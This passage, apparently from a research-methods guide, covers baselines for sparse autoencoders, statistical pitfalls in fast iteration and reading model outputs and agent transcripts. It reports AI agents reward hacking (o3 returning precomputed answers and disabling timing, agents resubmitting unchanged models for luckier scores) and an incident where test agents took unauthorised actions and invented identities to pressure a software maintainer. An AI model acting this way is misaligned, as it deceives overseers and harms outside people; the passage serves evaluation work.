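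Other papers measured their starting scores with poor test settings. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular 2025 papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported much lower scores for the models before training than official or standardized tests did. One paper reported that rewarding a model at random raised its score on the 500 problems by 21.4 points, compared with 28.8 for correct rewards. The paper put the model's starting score at about 49%, while Hochlehnert's team measured 64.3% for the same model. About 15 of the 21.4 points might therefore have come from the model learning to present its answers in the expected format, which a better prompt could have achieved.

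That is a reason to doubt the claim, but it doesn't refute it. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not retest the models before and after training. A better test might have raised both scores by 15 points, leaving the gain unchanged.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple methods

The best-documented case in alignment research is the sparse autoencoder, the method that disappointed Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind. At a given layer, the language model Gemma-2-2B represents each word or word fragment as 2,304 numbers. A sparse autoencoder might turn these into 73,728 features, of which all but about 160 are zero, and then try to rebuild the original numbers from them. A common form of training minimises

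‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where x is the original activity, x̂ the reconstruction and z the features. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the total size of the features, with λ setting the balance. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. Afterwards, a language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description, such as "Golden Gate Bridge".

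Nobody has a list of the concepts the model uses, so researchers can't check the features directly. They can test whether the features help with a task. The usual baseline is a linear probe, which multiplies each of the 2,304 numbers by a weight and adds up the results. It learns the weights from examples labelled by people or models.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on 500 concepts for each of four layers in two models. In the detection task, a method had to recognise texts containing a concept. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means the method always ranks a text with the concept above one without it. In the steering task, a method had to make the model include the concept in its answer. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on concept, relevance and fluency, and the final score was a kind of average that drops sharply if any of the three ratings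 is low.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (three kinds) | not tested | 0.615 to 0.741 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Autoencoder, feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

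"Difference in means" subtracts the model's average activity on texts without the concept from its average on texts with it. Word counting does not use the model's internal activity, yet it beat the autoencoder's described features by a wide margin.

The comparison wasn't quite equal, because most of the simple methods learned from 144 labelled examples per concept and the autoencoder used none. When it could use the same examples to pick a feature, its detection score rose to 0.917, so much of the loss came from bad feature descriptions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this. Better detection didn't improve steering, though. The linear probe was among the best methods at detection but one of the worst at steering, so researchers need to choose the baseline for each task.

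Kantamneni's team designed a stricter test. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and imagined a practitioner who tries five ordinary methods on each and picks whichever does best on validation data. They then added classifiers built on autoencoder features and checked whether the practitioner's test score rose. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an autoencoder-based classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The team had expected autoencoders to help when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, but found no meaningful improvement there either.

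*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* shows how easily a weak baseline can mislead. When autoencoder classifiers and baselines both read only the last word of a text, the autoencoders won on 2.2% of datasets. Their share rose to 19.6% when only they could use the whole text, then fell to 8.7% when the baselines could use it too. The team says it was "initially tricked by promising results" more than once, and that it really wanted autoencoders to win.

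In the DeepMind test that disappointed Nanda's team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests, including disguised ones. The linear probe scored 0.999 on new kinds of requests. Classifiers using about 20 features did well on familiar data but noticeably worse on the new kinds, although the researchers had expected that using only a few features would make a classifier less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

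However, an autoencoder helped the team prepare the probe's training data. The team noticed from a feature for question marks that only the harmless examples contained questions, and it removed such clues before training the probe. Otherwise, the probe might have learned to detect question marks. The team thinks it could have found the problem in other ways, given more time.

### What the defenders say

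Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that these comparisons test autoencoders on the wrong task. In each of them, the researcher names a concept in advance and tests whether a method can detect or produce it. Autoencoders are more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for, for example when studying what makes people click on a headline. Linear probes need labelled examples of a concept, so they can't be trained in that situation.

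This explains the pattern of results well, but methods for discovery need baselines too. Kantamneni's team first noticed the full-stop problem through an autoencoder feature, then found it again by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million words and word fragments and checking where it responded most. An autoencoder may still be quicker, or separate several patterns that a probe would merge, but researchers would have to show that by comparing it with a simple search.

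A second defence is that researchers chose the wrong features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) reports that features which respond to a concept are often poor at producing it, and that choosing features by their effect on the output works much better. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the tags that people put on forum posts. On several forums, the selected features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, a light form of fine-tuning, but prompting still did better. Prompting also improved in their test, perhaps because the tags were simpler concepts. That can't explain all of the autoencoder's improvement, because it nearly caught up with prompting on how well it brought the concept in.

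Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train models to follow instructions. It is the right baseline for someone who just wants a chatbot to mention baseball, but other ways of changing the model's internal activity are a better comparison for someone testing whether a feature influences the output.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of baseline in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained autoencoders with parts frozen at random values, or allowed to move only a little from them. These scored 0.87 on a standard measure of interpretability and 0.73 on targeted edits to the model, while normal autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72. Such scores therefore can't show that an autoencoder has learned the model's real concepts. The restricted autoencoders may still have learned something, since their other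 parts trained normally.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known. They find sparse autoencoders more compelling for discovery, or when one set of features can serve many questions.

### When a losing method deserves more time

Neural networks performed worse than other methods on many tasks for years, until larger datasets and faster chips allowed them to do better. A researcher in 2005 who dropped every method that did worse than a mature baseline would have dropped neural networks. But most methods that do worse than a baseline never overtake it, and the inventor of any of them could cite neural networks as a reason to keep working on it.

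One way to tell the difference is to run both methods at several sizes. Suppose the chatbot team's training gives a flip rate of 30% with 1,000 conversations, 25% with 2,000 and 20% with 4,000, while the prompt stays at 22% because it uses no training data. Then collecting 8,000 conversations is a reasonable bet. If the training rates are instead 21%, 20% and 20%, it isn't, unless the team has reason to think the prompt will stop working on the next model.

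Kantamneni's team also compared eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better as classifiers, but the trend could have been due to chance. The result is discouraging, though fourteen months is a short time and much of the design work aimed at better reconstruction.

It also helps to find out which part causes the loss, as the chatbot team could do with its answer key. In AxBench, the jump from 0.695 to 0.917 suggests that the descriptions were bad, which better labelling might fix. The choice of features for steering could also improve, since *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the usual statistical rankings still don't pick the best ones. DeepMind's results suggest a deeper problem, because a linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower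 on unfamiliar data. The reconstruction had lost information that no better choice of features could restore. Even so, Smith and colleagues say it is extremely hard to tell fixable problems from fundamental ones.

On this evidence, someone who needs to detect a known concept today should use a probe. Work on better autoencoders is easier to defend for steering and discovery, where researchers have found either a fixable cause of the poor results or a task that suits the baselines less well. Researchers who continue this work can test later versions on the comparison that autoencoders lost. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) does this, using Kantamneni's 113 tasks to compare a newer method with six kinds of autoencoder.

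## Iterating fast without fooling yourself

The chatbot team will probably need many attempts to beat the baselines. *My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025) explains why the time each attempt takes matters so much. Researchers usually start a project confused and need a series of results to find out what is going on. They can't collect these results in parallel, because each one shapes the next question.

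Suppose the team needs 30 experiments, each designed using the result of the one before. At one result per working day, this takes six weeks. At one every three working days, it takes eighteen. Ten times as many computers would let the team run ten experiments at once, but it would have to design nine of them without knowing the result of the first. If that result shows that the chatbot gives in mainly to users who claim to be experts, nine experiments on polite and rude wording will have been mostly wasted.

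### From a chat window to reinforcement learning

Perez tries an idea in the quickest form first and moves to a slower one only if he has to:

1. Send 10 to 100 messages to various models in a chat window, and reword the prompt when the answers show a misunderstanding.
2. Add one to ten ideal examples to the prompt, then as many as will fit.
3. Have the model write several answers to each message, and let a scoring model pick the best.
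4. Fine-tune the model on examples of good behaviour.
5. Use reinforcement learning, as a last resort, because it takes longer and needs more complicated code.

He would skip a step only for a very strong reason. The third step is a quick test for the fifth, since both depend on a score that rewards good answers. Suppose the chatbot team writes a score that rewards standing firm. If the highest-scoring of 100 answers tells the user to stop wasting everyone's time, the team learns that the score is wrong before training anything.

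Perez also keeps the experiments he runs often to about 16 hours, so a run that starts at 5 p.m. finishes by 9 a.m., leaving the working day to read the result and set up the next run. A 30-hour run gives a result only every other day. To stay under the limit, he uses a smaller model, a shorter prompt or fewer test questions. He considers 1,000 questions fairly safe and wouldn't go below 300.

### Velocity and contact with reality

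In an essay written a month after ChatGPT's release, alignment researcher Lawrence Chan urged newcomers to "touch reality" as soon as possible. He meant running an experiment or proving a theorem that could show their beliefs to be wrong. Writing code doesn't count until it gives that kind of feedback. He once spent a month on tree-structured networks because he thought language was obviously tree-shaped. He spent most of that month cleaning up the implementation, and he thinks trying the networks on a few small invented tasks would have exposed the problem much sooner.

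Chan also spent several months on a project that relied on Bayesian neural networks, which are supposed to estimate their own uncertainty. A colleague later found that many such algorithms, including the one Chan had used, often failed on simple four-dimensional test problems. In 2024, Chan wrote that he would no longer actively recommend the essay, partly because AI safety research had become much more experimental and others had since given the same advice.

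In *Velocity in Research*, a lecture for a Stanford course, Bernstein distinguishes velocity from progress. A student who tried many ideas this week and saw them all fail has made little progress but has high velocity, and Bernstein says he will be thrilled with that student. He thinks nearly every project has a "swamp", a long period when nothing works, and that researchers get out of it by trying many different things quickly.

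Bernstein's method is to choose one question a week and fake everything that isn't needed to answer it. One of his projects used an algorithm that tries different ways of organising an online team, such as with or without a hierarchy, and learns which works best. Nobody knew whether it would learn within a few rounds, so the researchers first simulated teams with roughly plausible numbers. They planned a test with people only after finding that the algorithm learned fast enough in simulation. Miranda (2026), who teaches Bernstein's approach, sums it up as "Vector first, then velocity". Vectoring means finding the biggest uncertainty, and a team that skips it can work quickly but answer unimportant questions.

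### The best of twenty variants

Fast iteration has a statistical cost. Suppose the chatbot team writes 20 new prompts, none of which has any effect, so the true flip rate is 40% for all of them. It scores each prompt on a fresh sample of 300 questions that the chatbot first answered correctly. The standard error of each score is

√(0.4 × 0.6/300) = 0.028, or 2.8 points.

The best of 20 independent scores is, on average, about 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the winning prompt will appear to improve the score by about 5 points. There is a 37% chance that at least one prompt scores two standard errors or more above the true value, which would look convincing if it were the only prompt the team had tried.

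The table shows how many points better than the truth the best variant will look, on average, when no variant has any effect.

| Variants tried | 300 questions each | 1,000 questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 5.3 | 2.9 |
| 150 | 7.5 | 4.1 |

As in the baseline comparison, scoring every variant on the same 300 questions reduces the noise. If every pair of prompts gives different results on 42 of the questions, the best of 20 prompts will look about 3 points better than the average one. But the team may then be choosing a prompt that just happens to suit those questions.

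Perez's minimum of 300 came from experiments in which he plotted trends across models, where a curve through many points averages out some of the noise. That is often too few for comparing two prompts, as the tie between the trained and prompted models showed.

It is still reasonable to pick the prompt with the best score, but that score is probably too optimistic. Suppose the prompts' true flip rates do differ, with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 3 points. The variance from real differences (3² = 9) is then about as large as the variance from chance (2.8² ≈ 8), so the team should expect the winner to keep only about 9/17 of its lead over the average in a second test. A prompt that scored 32% probably has a true rate of about 36%.

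Researchers worried about this before they had chatbots to test. In a short 2018 position paper, "Winner's Curse?", Sculley and colleagues argued that rigor in machine learning had not kept pace with new results, and gave examples where this had slowed progress. The title refers to the tendency of the winning bidder in an auction to be the one who overestimated the prize. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), which Steinhardt co-wrote, added that authors often propose many changes at once without testing them separately, although sometimes a single change accounts for the whole gain. A team that keeps every tweak that seemed to help will also not know which ones mattered.

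### Confirming the winner

The main remedy, as in tuning a baseline, is to keep a separate set of questions for the final score. When the search is over, the team scores the winning prompt and the original once on these questions. With 1,000 questions for each prompt, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so if the real improvement is from 40% to 35%, the measured difference would exceed two standard errors only about 60% of the time. With 2,000 for each, that rises to about 90%. The chatbot gets only 80% of questions right at first, so the team has to ask 2,500 to get 2,000 it can use.

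The test is reliable only the first time. If the winning prompt fails and the team tries another 20, then checks the new winner on the same questions, those questions are now helping to select the prompt. The team needs either new questions or a stricter threshold.

Training adds a second source of chance. Suppose runs that differ only in their random seed have true flip rates with a standard deviation of 2 points. Testing on more questions won't reduce this spread, because the trained models really are different. If the team trains 20 equally good variants once each and scores them on 300 questions, the best will look about 6.5 points better than it should, and it would still look almost 4 points better with unlimited questions. The team should therefore retrain the winning variant with several new seeds and report the average of the new runs only.

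Doing all this for every idea would be too much work. Nanda accepts case studies and rough evidence while a researcher is exploring, as long as they keep trying to disprove their own beliefs. Once there is a specific hypothesis, he asks for more careful measurement. The chatbot team can drop a prompt that makes the model rude after 20 messages, and needs the 2,000 questions only for the number it plans to publish.

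### How much care is worth the time

Leo Gao says that short feedback loops are incredibly important, but that a long and complex enough project will almost certainly contain a bug that invalidates weeks or months of work. Careful testing helps but slows everything down, and he doesn't know the right balance.

Long projects are vulnerable to silent bugs because a single bug can spoil every later result. Suppose the chatbot team runs one experiment a day for 40 working days, and each day's code changes have a 2% chance of introducing such a bug. The chance of at least one bug is 55%. If the team looks for bugs only at the end, it should expect to lose about 13 of its 40 experiments. If it checks every fifth day, and each check finds and fixes any bug present, the expected loss falls to about 2. Eight checks of two hours each take two working days and save, on average, more than ten days of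 experiments.

The check can be as simple as rerunning an early experiment to see whether it gives the same result. No check catches everything, so the real saving would be smaller, but the example suggests that frequent checks matter more than exhaustive ones. Perez improves his code when its poor quality is clearly slowing the project. That rule works for code that is awkward to use, but less well for silent bugs, which don't slow anyone down until someone finds them.

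Bernstein suggests doing this sort of work after running out of creative energy for the day. Nanda points out that some ways of working faster don't require being less careful, such as choosing better experiments, or logging where the time goes and automating the tedious parts.

### Results that disappear in larger models

Small models make experiments faster, but an effect may exist only in the small model. Scott Emmons raised this objection in a comment on Chan's essay. He said the methods in many reinforcement learning papers don't really work because researchers tried them only on toy examples. He recommended spending basically no time on toy examples when the idea is an empirical one, such as a better network design. He approved of simple experiments, such as prompting an existing model instead of training one. Chan agreed that toy results alone aren't enough.

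Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, document a case in which a result didn't carry over. They had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The metric was the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score of a student trained on correct labels − weak teacher's score).

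The teacher had about half a billion weights and the student 4 billion, so each training run took less than two hours. One of the agents' methods estimated which of the teacher's labels were likely to be wrong, partly from the student's preferences between two answers, and corrected them before training. It recovered 0.78 of the gap in predicting which of two chat answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 0.23.

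The researchers then tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, within the noise. The method needs the student to have clear preferences, and on the production data these were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for the preferences badly, since they tried only a one-word choice between A and B. The failure may therefore be due more to how they applied the method than to the method itself.

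A method can also work less well when the task changes. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method on the chat data recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics but only 0.47 in coding. Their second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics and made coding performance worse.

Other results from small models have carried over to larger ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models. The improvements held for all ten when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. These increases are modest, at most from 3 billion weights to 14 billion, and a commercial model may be much larger. Chen and colleagues also found that methods the agents had developed against only one benchmark didn't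 generalise.

A small model is therefore useful for checking whether the code runs, which is one of Nanda's main uses for it. To find out whether an effect will hold in larger models, the chatbot team needs to test several sizes. If its training cuts the flip rate by 12 points in a model with 1 billion weights, 8 points with 3 billion and 4 points with 9 billion, the team shouldn't expect much from a model with 27 billion. Cuts of 12, 11 and 12 points would be much more encouraging.

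### When agents run the experiments

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own, have made experiments much cheaper. In the study by Chen and colleagues, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and started again. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per problem. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the study's human researchers earned $150 an hour.

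Sycophancy, which is close to the chatbot team's own problem, was the hardest of the ten problems. After 221 attempts, the best method had closed 26% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 82% for deception.

The agents made so many attempts that picking the best inflates the result more than it would for a human team, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge this about their own scores. To limit the problem, they used three separate kinds of test. The agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks and tried to raise them. The researchers then chose among the leading methods using a benchmark the agents never saw. For the final test they used Petri, an automated audit that holds conversations with the model, and made no choices based on its results. The selected methods did better than the untrained models on almost every problem and conversation length.

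Agents also exploit noise on purpose. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of the 39 the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". If the chatbot team's agents could rescore a useless prompt ten times, each on a fresh sample of 300 questions, the best score would be more than 4 points above the prompt's true score. Wen and colleagues also saw agents pick lucky random seeds. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was as strict as around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

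Checking research hasn't become cheaper as fast as producing it. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 in model fees, or roughly $6 for each of 150 methods. Having a researcher on $150 an hour spend an hour reviewing each method would cost $22,500. Chen and colleagues reduced this work by having each agent describe its method before seeing any results, then having a second AI system compare the description with the code. People still have to rely on an AI reviewer, though. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could look compelling but contain critical errors that neither people nor agents notice.

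Outsiders often lack the records they need to check such work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found that 83% release their code but only 38% release random seeds and run logs. Without these, a reader can't easily tell whether the code produced the published number. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) tested agents on four papers in twelve runs. It argues that someone has to define what counts as acceptable evidence for each result, because being able to write code, run it and compare the outputs doesn't settle that.

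Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. This applies most clearly to problems that already have a usable score. The revised version of Chen's report, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), limits its claims to tasks that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. The chatbot team has a usable score, so it could let agents try 150 variants over a weekend, provided it records every attempt and keeps the confirmation questions out of the agents' reach. On Monday, the team could retrain the top three with new seeds and read the code behind them.

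## Reading raw data and model outputs

The tester judged the chatbot's original 320 flips by hand. That is too slow for 150 variants, so the team writes a script that counts a flip whenever the chatbot's second reply contains an apology or a phrase like "you're right". After training, the script counts 256 flips in 800 conversations, or 32%. The team had decided in its draft abstract that a rate above 30% would refute its main claim.

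Someone then reads a random 50 of the 256 flips. In 35, the chatbot does abandon its answer. In the other 15, it apologises but repeats its first answer, as in "I'm sorry for the confusion, but the capital of Australia is Canberra". The training probably made such replies more common, because it used conversations in which the assistant politely keeps its answer. The script therefore penalises the trained model for doing what the team wanted.

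If 30% of the counted flips are false, the real flip rate is about 22%. The script can also miss flips, so the team reads 50 of the 544 conversations it counted as "kept" and finds two in which the chatbot changes its answer without apologising. Correcting for both errors gives a flip rate of about 25%, with a rough 95% range of 20% to 31%. That range still includes the 30% limit, so the team should fix the script and rescore every conversation from both the untrained and trained models.

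### What to look for

In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, Karpathy starts by spending hours scanning thousands of examples, before writing any neural network code. He has found duplicates and corrupted images and labels this way. He then writes simple code to sort the examples by anything he can think of, such as the type of label, and looks at the outliers, which almost always reveal a bug.

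| Fault | How it could occur in the chatbot project | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | The same questions are in the training and test sets | The training looks better than it is |
| Wrong labels | The answer key gives Sydney as Australia's capital | Giving up a wrong answer counts as a flip |
| Leaked answers | The prompt still contains the answer key from an earlier test | The chatbot keeps its answers because it can see they are right |
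| Broken formatting | The user's objection is missing from some test conversations | The chatbot keeps its answer because nobody objected |
| Parser errors | The script treats every apology as a flip | The flip rate is too high |

The team's own code can introduce leaked answers and broken formatting that aren't in the original question file. Karpathy therefore looks at the data immediately before it enters the network, converting it from numbers back into readable form. He says this has saved him more times than he can count.

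Reading data also gives researchers ideas. Wei wrote a note called "Manually inspect data" in 2023, and in his slides for a 2024 talk, *Intuitions on language models*, he compared looking at data to training "your biological neural net". He once labelled an entire set of lung cancer images by hand, and the intuitions he gained led to several papers. Greg Brockman of OpenAI, whom Willison (2025) quotes, said inspecting data manually has "probably the highest value-to-prestige ratio of any activity in machine learning".

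### A procedure for reading

1. Pick about 50 examples with a random number generator. The first 50 in a file may all be about the same subject.
2. Read each one and write down a verdict before looking at its score. Someone who knows that the script counted a flip will tend to see one.
3. Note anything odd in a few words, and group the notes into categories once there are enough of them.
4. Go through the sample again and count how many examples fall into each category.
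5. Read the extremes, such as the highest and lowest scores and the longest and shortest replies.

Nanda warns that it is very easy to cherry-pick without meaning to, so he wants any case studies that test a hypothesis to use randomly sampled examples. His one exception is a claim that something exists, which a single example can prove.

Extreme cases are useful for finding faults. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, suggest reading successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the system may have found a shortcut, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. The team should leave these examples out when it estimates how common a fault is.

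The first reading should also be open-ended, which conflicts with the advice to draft an abstract before the experiments. In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) gave students invented data on the body mass index and daily step count of 1,786 people. They asked one group to test three hypotheses, such as a difference between men and women in average steps, and to say what else it could conclude. They asked the other group only what it concluded. Plotting steps against body mass index revealed a waving gorilla, but testing the hypotheses didn't require a plot, and the students who were given hypotheses often didn't make one.

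Yanai and Lercher say the students without hypotheses were almost five times more likely to find the gorilla. But their figure of 4.8 is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in probability. If 30% of one group had found it, an odds ratio of 4.8 would mean 67% of the other group did. The comparison also covers only 33 students, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

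*The data-hypothesis relationship*, a critique, objects that finding an irrelevant gorilla is not much like having a scientific insight. That is a reasonable objection to the experiment as a study of discovery, but it has less force for data inspection, because a gorilla in a file of health records is excellent evidence that someone made the records up. In their reply, *The data-hypothesis conversation*, Yanai and Lercher repeat that open exploration has its own weakness because it produces many false ideas. The chatbot team can use both approaches by reading its first 50 conversations with no particular question in mind, then going back to the draft to test whatever it noticed.

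### How many examples are enough

If a share p of all conversations has some fault, a random sample of n conversations contains at least one faulty one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share with the fault | 50 read | 300 read | 3,000 read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 39% | 95% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% | 95% |

Fifty conversations are therefore enough to find most common faults but will usually miss rare ones. If a reader finds no faults, the same formula gives an upper limit on how common they are likely to be. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 50 conversations show no faults, a fault could still affect up to about 6% of all conversations. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the team would have to read 3,000 conversations, which takes 100 hours at two minutes each, compared with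 less than two hours for the first 50.

These figures hold only if the reader recognises every fault. They also show why reading alone is not enough. Perez favours looking at raw samples but says this becomes hard when there are many, for example when comparing settings. He recommends finding an automatic measure of whatever the reader is looking for. The team meant the apology script to be such a measure, but it failed because they wrote it before reading enough replies to know how the chatbot apologises.

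### When the answer key is wrong

Widely used test sets contain many labelling errors. In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller examined ten of them, covering images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged labels that looked wrong, and human checkers confirmed about half of them as errors. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in ImageNet, a well-known image collection. Larger networks reproduced more of the systematic label errors, so correcting the labels could put a smaller network ahead of a larger one on test sets with more mislabelled images.

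If 3% of the chatbot team's 800 "correct" answers are actually wrong, the chatbot should change those 24 answers when a user objects. This could raise the flip rate by as much as 3 percentage points, more than the 2-point gap between the trained model and the one-sentence prompt.

Tests of AI agents can have far more errors, because each task needs instructions, a working environment and a way to check the outcome. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the airline part of τ-Bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer under a written company policy. They began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, especially those where stronger agents did relatively worse, then used AI models to look for grading mistakes and checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had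 an official solution that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

Kirgis's team measured the share of tasks an agent gets right five times out of five. When they removed the faulty tasks, the average over 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These averages imply that agents scored less than 2% on the removed tasks, so half the test had been measuring almost nothing. But a search that starts with failures is better at finding faults that lower scores than faults that raise them, so 40.0% could be too high.

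In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for an exception to the policy, so the transcripts also contained something close to a flip rate. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar benchmark scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and break the policy.

### What transcripts of AI agents contain

An agent's transcript records its messages, its commands and their output, and can run to dozens of pages. METR, an organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, reads transcripts to check whether agents earned their scores. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for graphics chips. Its program found the answer the scoring system had already calculated and returned it. The program also disabled a step needed for accurate timing, so it appeared to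 be almost infinitely fast. Getting a high score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task is called reward hacking.

On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, METR first read the runs with abnormally high scores and found cheating in three groups of tasks. It then read every o3 run in those groups and found far more cases, many of them failed attempts that had left ordinary scores and so were missed in the first reading. On another set of tasks, HCAST, METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs, so a random sample of 50 runs would have had only a 30% chance of including a cheating run.

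Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and used AI models to help read the transcripts for four of them. In eight cases, an agent had found the answer online, in the published dataset or a paper. Other agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. A benchmark may give zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's card details, although the leak is much worse for the customer. The team also discovered that an agent from the official τ-Bench code had real test questions among its prompt examples, and had to discard runs it had already paid for.

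Some of the faults made agents look worse than they were. On three benchmarks, about 40% of failed attempts ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, though the obstacle didn't necessarily cause the failure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, analysed 6,390 transcripts for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* and found similar problems, including faulty tools and models that refused to do the task.

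Reading transcripts after a run has finished can be too late to prevent harm. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Staff read the transcripts only after an alert about unusual network traffic exposed the activity. A random sample of 20 finished runs would have had about an 85% chance of including at least one of the ten, but the agent would already have contacted real people. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block such actions while a test is running.

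### Handing the reading to AI models

Researchers with thousands of long transcripts need a way to analyse them automatically, and the simplest is a keyword search. Dubois and colleagues read some transcripts to find out why a model had done unexpectedly badly on hacking tasks, and found that it sometimes declined to take steps it called too dangerous. They then searched all the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many different ways. They therefore wrote definitions of four degrees of refusal for an AI model to apply, since it can recognise a refusal in any wording.

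AI readers also make mistakes. They sometimes start doing the task in a transcript instead of grading it, report things that aren't there, or lose track of long texts. Dubois and colleagues recommend making the reader quote the relevant lines and explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. They also suggest including an "other" category, because a reader asked only about refusals may not mention anything else. People should then check a sample of both the transcripts the AI reader flagged and those it didn't.

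*MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) describes a collection of 10,919 transcripts that METR built for testing AI readers. The best readers caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs when they were set to raise false alarms on 5% of the harmless ones. If a reader this good checks 10,000 runs and 0.7% of them involve cheating, it will catch about 60 of the 70 cheating runs and raise about 500 false alarms. People then have to read roughly 560 runs instead of 10,000, but only about one in nine of those will involve cheating.

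The AI readers could perform worse in real use. Most of the bad behaviour in the collection comes from models that METR had told to misbehave, and it is often obvious. METR also estimates that 6% of the 8,229 runs it presumed harmless without checking by hand have the wrong label, so it tested the AI readers only on runs that people had reviewed. The AI readers were much better at detecting deliberate underperformance when they could see the model's written reasoning, which helps only if that reasoning accurately reflects what the model is doing.

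Checking the same outputs with two different methods can help estimate how many problems both missed. On one set of RE-Bench runs, METR compared reading the high-scoring runs with using an AI reader. Both methods found the same two cases of cheating, the high-score method found one more, and the AI reader found two more. The AI reader therefore found two of the high-score method's three cases. If it found two-thirds of all cases, the four it found imply a total of six, including one that both methods missed. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. With numbers this small the estimate is very rough, and it is too low if both methods miss the same subtle cases.

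Kirgis and colleagues argue that one unreliable model can still usefully check another, because looking for a specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing a task of thousands of steps. METR's results support this for obvious misbehaviour. The chatbot team's AI reader has an even easier job, since it only has to decide whether the second answer matches the first. The team should compare the AI reader's verdicts with its own on 50 random conversations from the untrained model and 50 from the trained one. If the AI reader makes the same errors on both, the comparison between the models may still be sound. But if it has trouble only with polite refusals to change an answer, it will repeat the script's mistake.

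## Checking whether a surprising result is a bug

The chatbot team retrains its model on more conversations and measures a flip rate of 2%, though the members had expected about 20%. Leo Gao's rule of thumb is that a shocking result in a researcher's own experiment is 80% likely to be a bug until proven otherwise. He looks for bugs first and fits a theory to the data only after ruling them out. He warns that a hidden bug may remain even then.

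### Why surprise makes a bug more likely

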